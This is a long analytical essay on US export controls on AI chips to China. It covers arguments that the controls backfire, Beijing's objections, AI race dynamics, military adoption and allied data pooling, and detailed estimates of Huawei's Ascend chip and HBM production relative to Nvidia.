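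For chips, the effect works mainly through customers. A Chinese chip factory that can buy the best American machines has no reason to risk its output on a Chinese one. Without orders, the Chinese toolmaker can't test its machine in production, where most improvements come from. A ban gives the toolmaker customers who have no alternative. Huawei's chips benefit in the same way, because programmers must now make them work. Shortages also encourage efficiency. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on H800s, wrote its own low-level code to make up for the slower links between those chips.

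This argument holds only if China would have invested less, or less effectively, without the controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing's chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan came years earlier. That is a good answer to the claim that Washington gave China the idea, but a weaker one to the point about customers. Beijing had the plan and the money before 2022, but Chinese AI companies still mostly bought Nvidia chips. The controls gave those companies their own reason to cooperate with the plan. How much this has sped up Chinese chipmaking is hard to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

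Export controls on American satellites offer a partial precedent. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same strict export rules as weapons. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, then sold China satellites that it advertised as free of parts subject to those rules, and Congress loosened the restrictions in the 2010s. But European companies could already build good satellites, whereas the Netherlands and Japan have imposed their own controls on chipmaking machines, so China has to develop the most advanced ones itself.

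Even if the controls eventually backfire, they could be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they set China back three years now but make it self-sufficient in 2035 instead of 2045. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power by 2030 should support the controls, but someone who expects its effects to spread over several decades should oppose them, because the United States would lose its leverage while it still needed it. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and these scholars is therefore about how soon powerful AI will matter, and only partly about China.

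The backfire argument also applies more to chips than to the machines that make them. Selling chips while withholding machines would weaken both China's incentive and its ability to build its own chip industry. American policy looked somewhat like this early in 2026. The administration had moved to allow H200 sales, and in June Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge.

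### Beijing's objections

China's Commerce Ministry has protested since 2022 that Washington stretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, and the United States replied that trade judges can't review its security decisions. The ministry objected again when BIS extended the controls to remote access in November 2026. Global Times paraphrased the ministry as saying that the measures undermined market rules and disrupted the global chip supply chain.

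The complaint has some merit. Nearly every advanced chip has civilian uses, so a government that restricts whatever might help an army can restrict most of a modern economy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which is a much broader aim than denying China particular weapons. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for export licences, a payment that did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed to American security.

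Beijing concludes that China must rely on itself. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government trade research institute, told Global Times of the export restrictions that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The record since 2022 partly supports him. Washington allowed the A800, the H800 and the H20, then restricted all three. The H200 shipments stopped in November 2026 even though Nvidia had approval. A Chinese company that plans a data centre around American chips therefore takes a risk that relaxing the rules won't fully remove. This is also a problem for Nvidia's argument, because dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and buyers know that it might.

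Beijing's position also has weaknesses. Beijing claims that the controls made self-reliance necessary, but it already had plans for self-reliance by 2015. It also justifies its own export controls on gallium and rare earths on national-security grounds. Commentators in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, have reason to play down any damage from the American controls. The Commerce Ministry's protests are weak evidence that those controls hurt China, at least for now, because the ministry would have less reason to protest if they only helped Chinese chipmakers.

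### The race itself

Critics also dispute that the United States and China are in a race at all. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if neither side was racing. The administration has since used that language in its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which also suggested steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. When winning is the aim, any rule that slows an American company seems to help China.

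Abroad, the controls can make an offer of safety talks look like another attempt to hold China back. At the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions. The controls haven't prevented all agreement, though. That November, two years after the controls began, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was modest and required no inspections, whereas a limit on training powerful models would require them, and therefore much more trust.

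*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, provides a simple mathematical model for comparing this objection with Amodei's claim that a wide lead gives the leader time for safety. In the model, several teams each choose how much care to take, and taking care slows them down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. A team far ahead on skill can be careful and still win, as Amodei argues. But teams also take less care the more they dislike the thought of a rival winning. Export controls may encourage care by widening the gap in skill, but also discourage it by deepening the hostility. If they leave China only a few months behind, they may still cause most of the hostility while adding little safety.

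All this matters for policy only if the race is avoidable, which it may not be. Chinese developers might go as fast as they can whatever Washington does, and American companies also compete with one another and would continue to if China dropped out. Huang, for one, does not object to a race. In the same Senate statement in which he defends selling American technology to the world, he says that America "must win the global AI competition". Lifting the controls without an agreement would give Chinese developers more chips and leave the American companies racing each other, so a consistent opponent of the race would offer to relax the controls only in exchange for limits that both countries could check.

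## The case that allies and military adoption matter more than chips

Some scholars and defence officials argue that power goes to states that use a technology widely, in the economy and in the armed forces, and that America's allies can add data no rival could collect alone. They doubt that the country with the best chips and models will gain the most from AI, an assumption that supporters and opponents of export controls mostly share. Their view is compatible with supporting the controls, but it makes chips a secondary matter.

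### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a rising power overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than anyone else, which raises productivity almost everywhere. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving, come to be used in almost every industry, and become more valuable as other technologies change to fit them. Many earlier scholars thought that a rising power overtakes its rivals by dominating the new industries of its day.

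*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, goes through the historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had a large class of engineers who could put machinery to work in many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers then spread faster and further through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

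Ding explains these differences largely by training. A country needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones, and it can train them through evening lectures for mechanics, as Britain did, or through computer science degrees. For AI, the number of firms and agencies that can fit a model into their daily work would then matter more than the quality of the top few laboratories. Ding thinks the United States is well placed by that measure. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Ding argues that China is much better at producing new AI than at spreading it, citing the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

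The reviewers found the book's history persuasive but questioned what it proves. David Kang objected that Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, was never likely to overtake it. Ding replied that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, whereas China's is now at about 65%. That shows the challenge was serious, but Kang also mentions Japan's failure to reform its economy, which could still explain why the challenge faded. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen worried that Ding judges institutions to be good because the technology spread, which would make his theory less useful for predicting the next winner than for explaining past ones.

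### How electricity reached the armed forces

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the argument to war, with electricity as its main case. Electricity improved many things, including field communications, searchlights, submarine engines and the aiming of naval guns, and it made arms factories more productive. These changes took decades because armed forces had to train electricians and change how they worked. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give orders to a captain at sea.

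Armed forces also relied on civilian industry for skilled people and parts, which gave Britain a large advantage over Russia. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical company. When the First World War began, one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow Russian communications, including marching orders, and took about 100,000 prisoners.

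To check whether Russia was backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer kinds of skill, and found Russia much closer to Britain. The test is sensible, but it compares only two countries.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more through many small improvements in logistics, communications and intelligence than through any single weapon. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s, and a lead of a few months in models would matter very little.

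There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Wei and Solingen ask whether it might drive its own spread by replacing workers. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI system can write the software that connects it to an army's other systems. War also shortens delays in adoption. *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, an Atlantic Council brief by Zuber and Herr (2026), describes Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines satellite images, radar and drone reconnaissance. Delta helped cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to about two minutes in the fastest cases. Zuber and Herr credit the combination of data rather than any single advanced sensor or weapon. This supports Ding and Dafoe's view of where the gains come from, but not their view of how long those gains take.

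### Pooling data with allies

The argument for alliances starts from the same doubt about frontier technology. *The Path of Least Resistance* (Konaev and Chahal, 2021) called America's alliances a "force multiplier" against China and Russia. One reason is how models learn to recognise things. A program that finds missile launchers in photographs learns from examples that people have labelled, and it does badly with anything rare in those examples. If they all come from deserts, it may miss a launcher in a snowy forest.

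Allies collect different data because they watch different places with different equipment. Norway watches the seas off northern Russia, Poland watches Belarus and Kaliningrad, and Japan and Australia watch much of the western Pacific. Together they could supply a model with more labelled data, from more sensors and regions, than any rival can gather alone. China would find it harder to acquire decades of other countries' sonar recordings than to smuggle chips.

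The benefit comes from variety, since another ten thousand pictures of the same airfield would do little to improve a model. China also has a large satellite fleet, and its government can impose one set of labels on everything the fleet collects.

Allies may not have to hand over their secrets to pool data. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it out for another round. Konaev and Chahal also mention forms of encryption that let a computer work on data without revealing it. But none of these methods fixes inconsistent labels. If one country marks every tracked vehicle as a tank and another separates tanks from artillery, the shared model learns from contradictory examples.

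Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs intelligence policy at NATO, described a similar problem at a conference in Denver in May 2026. Two members each train a model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities, and send a NATO commander contradictory reports. The commander has no agreed way to decide which one to trust. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports Lynch's conclusion that the path to allied intelligence advantage "runs primarily through governance", not necessarily through more capability.

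Lynch used "governance" to mean rules on how countries train and document their models, how they mark intelligence that AI helped produce, and how confident a model must be before a commander acts on its output. Lynch's claim is narrower than Ding's. It concerns what NATO should do next with the sensors and software it can already get, and an alliance short of chips might need a different priority.

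### Dependence inside the alliance

The concentration of AI in American companies gives Washington an advantage but makes everyone else dependent, which many people in allied countries see as a risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. Most other countries use the leading models through services that a foreign company can withdraw or a foreign government can shut off. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, including for allied governments. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

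The worry is older than that order. Konaev and Chahal quote the experts behind France's AI strategy, who wanted Europe to avoid becoming "digital colonies" of Chinese and American giants. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europeans paid for their own system, Galileo, even though the United States never cut them off. The argument that export controls push China to build substitutes may therefore also apply to America's allies.

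American AI companies also depend on foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. But Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping them did not stop the June order. Most allies can't realistically build a fully independent alternative either. Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on course to develop frontier models independently. They cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. They also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings.

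If every ally trained its own model to be independent, NATO would have more of the contradictory reports that Lynch worries about. Sharing one American model would reduce the contradictions, but Washington could switch it off, and its mistakes would mislead all the allies at once.

### What this view asks for, and the reply

Lynch wants NATO members to adopt common formats for describing data, common documentation for models, and standard connections between systems, so that a new partner can join without custom engineering. Zuber and Herr would make such standards compulsory for new surveillance systems and cloud services by 2029. They also want members to put part of their planned increase in defence spending into shared cloud systems, the core of which would be running by 2027. Each country would keep ownership of its data and choose what to release.

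Zuber and Herr would judge a cloud provider more by its encryption and auditing than by where its servers are. This makes technical sense, since location alone doesn't make a server secure. It also suits American providers, including Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services to NATO and supported the brief. Even if encryption keeps a provider's staff from reading the data, a government can still order the provider to stop the service.

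Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask for negotiated guarantees of access, AI capacity shared between neighbouring countries, and computers under national control that can run open-weight models for sensitive work. They estimate that those computers would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, while competing at the frontier would cost billions. A country that fell back on these computers would be using a weaker model than those at the frontier, and the best open-weight models currently come from China.

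Supporters of denying chips to rivals reply that using AI widely also takes many chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) called computing power the likely "decisive factor" in the competition with China and said that developers need it to deploy powerful systems as well as to train them. Training a model is a single large job, but the computing needed to run it grows with every user and task.

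China's behaviour gives this reply some support. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines than about reaching artificial general intelligence. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to limited access to computing power and capital. If Ding is right, the shortage of computing power may have pushed China towards the competition that matters more, which would weaken the case for denying it chips.

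Supporters of chip controls can also point to Russia's experience with electricity. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian industry could not make the high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments it had bought abroad. But Russia's defeat at Tannenberg came in the first month of the war, so a wartime shortage of parts can hardly explain it. China also has a far stronger industrial base than Russia had in 1914.

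How well the reply works depends on how armed forces use AI. Giving every analyst and staff officer a large language model would take a lot of computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles needs only a small model, which can run on a chip well below the export limits. The computing power needed for a given level of performance also keeps falling, so armed forces that can make do with older capabilities need fewer chips. Feith's own examples of a new kind of warfare are Israel's strikes on Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. Neither country leads in frontier models, though neither faced an American chip embargo.

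The three views make different predictions about matters of fact:

| Question | Where the views part |
|---|---|
| Can China's own chips replace American ones? | Supporters of denial say not soon. Opponents say the controls are speeding it up. |
| How much computing power does China have? | Supporters of denial think too little to keep up, if enforcement works. Huang has said China has all the chips it needs. |
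| Does more computing power keep American models ahead? | Supporters of denial expect the gap to grow. Opponents expect shortages to make Chinese developers more efficient. |
| How fast do armed forces benefit from better models? | Anthropic says a state can field a new capability within weeks. Ding and Dafoe expect the main effects to take decades. |
| What do allies add? | The alliance view expects data that no rival can match. Feith expects computing power to matter most. |
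| How secure is America's own chip supply? | Supporters of denial count allied factories as a strength. Reliance on Taiwan could make them a weakness. |
| Do controls hold back Russia, Iran and North Korea? | Denial should work best on states with no advanced chip industry, unless their weapons need only chips that are easy to buy. |

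## How far China's own chips can replace American ones

Chinese companies can design capable AI chips but cannot yet make many of them. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, so forecasts for China usually start with Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

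Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei. Its average chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and Huawei's to 0.59, a 6.6-fold difference. Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's total output is therefore about 26 times Huawei's.

### The memory behind 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI's estimate starts from memory, because Huawei cannot finish a chip without it. Huawei's AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend, take different kinds of memory, and Epoch AI matched each version with the supplies that fit it:

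| Chip | Memory and its source | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile built up in 2024 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies. Either version of the 950 has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, and a 910C has about three-quarters. The 1.07 million 950s are therefore equivalent to about 540,000 H100s, and the 910Cs to about 330,000. The sum, about 870,000, is close to the total from Epoch AI's full model.

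Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which Huawei apparently designed to work without HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. The slower speed matters little when a model is processing a prompt, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together and so does many calculations with each parameter it fetches, but it matters much more when the model generates its answer one token at a time. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles answer generation and training.

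Some of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two Asian distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but that figure is also a company target, so the match is only a partial check.

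### Why HBM runs out first

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins DRAM dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, etches thousands of vertical holes through them, fills the holes with metal and stacks the dies so that the connections line up. One bad layer can ruin the stack. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of HBM, and that HBM now accounts for half the cost of making an AI chip.

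Chinese companies anticipated the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, count 13 million HBM stacks that reached China, mostly from Samsung, including seven million in the month between the announcement and full enforcement. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to be used up in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smugglers and Chinese factories for HBM.

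The most important of those factories belong to CXMT, which is already a serious competitor in ordinary DRAM. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September. Its progress in HBM has been slower. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT must process between two and four times as much silicon as SK Hynix to make the same amount of working memory. It still planned to begin limited production by the end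 of the year.

In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. This could be a problem for the 950DT, which needs about one terabyte a second from each of its four stacks, because standard HBM3 supplies only about 0.8. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks optimistic. The shortage is already raising prices. Chinese companies that get HBM through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price, and in September Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

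Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to processor manufacturing rather than memory as the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to have spare capacity. They estimated that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would supply millions of Ascend dies. But SMIC also makes phone processors and serves Huawei's competitors, so its capacity may fall short of China's total demand even if it seems ample for Huawei. If processors run out before memory does, Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese-made HBM become upper limits.

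### What changes by 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It assumed that CXMT would start 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. It also assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers took a larger share.

On these assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Huawei would make around 1 million H100e that year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. By then Huawei would gain more from better processors than from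 more memory.

Huawei looks somewhat stronger when measured by memory bandwidth, a fairer measure than arithmetic for running models. By that measure, its output of chips using Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also compares better per dollar. A 950DT probably costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either chip, but 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from the B300.

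Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, four times the value of the trade that Amodei thinks smugglers would struggle to hide. SMIC would also have to make processors for about ten million more chips.

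In a generous scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and devote 30% of them to HBM. They would then produce 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. This would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because Huawei has published no specifications for the chip it depends on. It also suggests that China could by then produce computing power on the scale that Nvidia reached around 2026, which might be plenty for many military and commercial uses.

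Huawei has since moved faster than Epoch AI assumed. At its conference in September 2026, it moved the release of the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that a system of 4,096 of these chips will perform 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, so each chip will roughly match an H100 at 8-bit speed. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the chip's memory bandwidth at 9.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B300. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) adds that the companion 960PR will have twice the 4-bit speed Huawei had led people to expect.

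Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. With the 960DT on sale, the ratio would be about nine. But the new chip won't necessarily raise the total computing power Huawei can produce. It has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei gets about a third less computing power from each gigabyte by making the 960DT instead of the 950DT. Huawei admitted at the same conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

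### Why the forecasts differ

Estimates of Huawei's production vary by a factor of several, though most of the authors agree on the conclusion.

| Forecast | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Computing power in 2026, as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, from CXMT's HBM alone | No figure |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
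| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two logic dies, so counts of dies run well above counts of finished chips. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, on top of the dies Huawei already had from TSMC. They expected only 805,000 finished chips because HBM was scarce. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. A forecast of "a few million", like the one press reports attributed to White House officials, is therefore believable for logic dies but not for finished chips.

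The forecasters also treat memory differently. McGuire doubled the highest public estimates for the high case, without modelling the memory supply. Patel and colleagues did model it, but dismissed low-power DRAM as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. Huawei then built the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total, around what appears to be that kind of memory. Estimates of China's HBM supply also differ widely. Grunewald and Akula estimated in February 2026 that Chinese factories could supply enough HBM that year for about 600,000 chips, at least twice Patel and colleagues' figure.

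McGuire's conclusion holds despite most of this uncertainty, because Nvidia is growing so fast. Even in the high case, where Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, their combined computing power falls to 2% of Nvidia's. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That calculation used Huawei's old timetable, under which the 960 would arrive too late to count, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

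All these figures compare Huawei with Nvidia and leave out each country's other chip designers. Including the others, such as Cambricon in China and Google in America, would raise America's total by more than China's. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone added computing power equal to about a third of Nvidia's in 2025.

### Chipmaking without the best machines

SMIC's processors lag because, without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the company has to print each layer in several passes. Its machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and this is too long to print the finest lines in a single exposure. Each pass instead prints a coarser pattern whose lines fall between those of the previous pass, and the patterns have to align to within a few nanometres. The method works, but every extra pass takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

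SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found real progress in density but much poorer efficiency than foreign competitors achieve. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030, since SMIC's next process should add only about 20%.

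Defects make the disadvantage worse for large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yield is below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, while TSMC's is about 90%.

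This probably explains why Huawei's 950 has less computing power than the 910C it replaces, which McGuire reads as a sign of trouble in Chinese factories. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, shrinking the die that much would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Huawei could use large dies for the 910C because many of them came from TSMC.

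TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies despite the controls. The orders came through intermediaries, including the Chinese firm Sophgo, which TSMC stopped supplying after engineers matched the dies to Huawei's processors. TSMC says it complied with the rules. Each 910C uses two dies, so the supply was enough for about 1.4 million chips, and Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by mid-2026. Huawei's figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore reflect a good deal of Taiwanese and Korean manufacturing.

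China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China's work on advanced lithography machines to pay off only after 2030. A prototype is far from a machine that can run reliably in a factory, but the report makes it harder to assume that SMIC's limits will last long into the 2030s.

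The existing controls have gaps. As of September 2025, even some SMIC plants could still buy ASML's older immersion machines. When Washington restricts a new type of equipment, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to follow, if they do at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place large orders. CXMT was still off the Entity List in February 2026. Grunewald and Akula say this is largely because Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns about 45% of its revenue in China. They cite an estimate that CXMT has enough equipment to keep expanding its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

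### Linking more chips and stacking them

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 spans 16 racks, and any chip in it can send data to any other at 400 gigabytes a second. The 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable system can send data to each other at 900 gigabytes a second, but only at about 100 to chips outside that group. Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect as many as 8,192 chips.

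A network that large cannot give every pair of chips a fast connection. Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips must pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei's stated speed of about one terabyte a second for each chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. The company has not published measurements of how well the whole system performs.

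Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so the bandwidth of the links matters less. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but it has seen too few results from real use to conclude that such systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

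Huawei cannot build many systems this large. McGuire calculated that even with very high production, Huawei could finish only about 600 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its racks. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 large systems, which would contain about 400,000 chips if all were CloudMatrix 384s.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing, and some signals can travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long one across a single die. Huawei says its first stacked phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. It also claims 41% lower power consumption and a 13% higher peak speed, but it measured these at different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

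Phone processors are easier to stack than AI chips because they are smaller and give off less heat. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will contain two good ones. For 800-square-millimetre dies from the same production line, the share would be only 1% or 2%, although testing dies before bonding them would raise it. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone processor. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made with a far more advanced process.

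China has a large packaging industry, and the export controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond dies. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

### Software that developers avoid

A chip could reach its published speed only with perfect software. On one Nvidia system, switching from one program for running models to another raised output from 1,920 tokens a second per chip to 9,228. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, came out more than a decade after CUDA, and developers still complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its published speed is about 76% of the H100's.

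American chips are hardest to replace for training, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

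Software is also where Huawei could catch up fastest, since export controls don't stop Chinese programmers from fixing bugs. The 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to move CUDA programs to it. Huawei says it has released all of CANN as open source, so outside developers can find and fix faults.

### Whether the controls speed China up

Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. It had already launched the chip fund and Made in China 2025, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness to overcome by 2030. Huawei sold an AI chip in 2019, three years before the first controls on AI chips, but TSMC manufactured it. Nvidia still supplied about 90% of China's AI chips before the controls.

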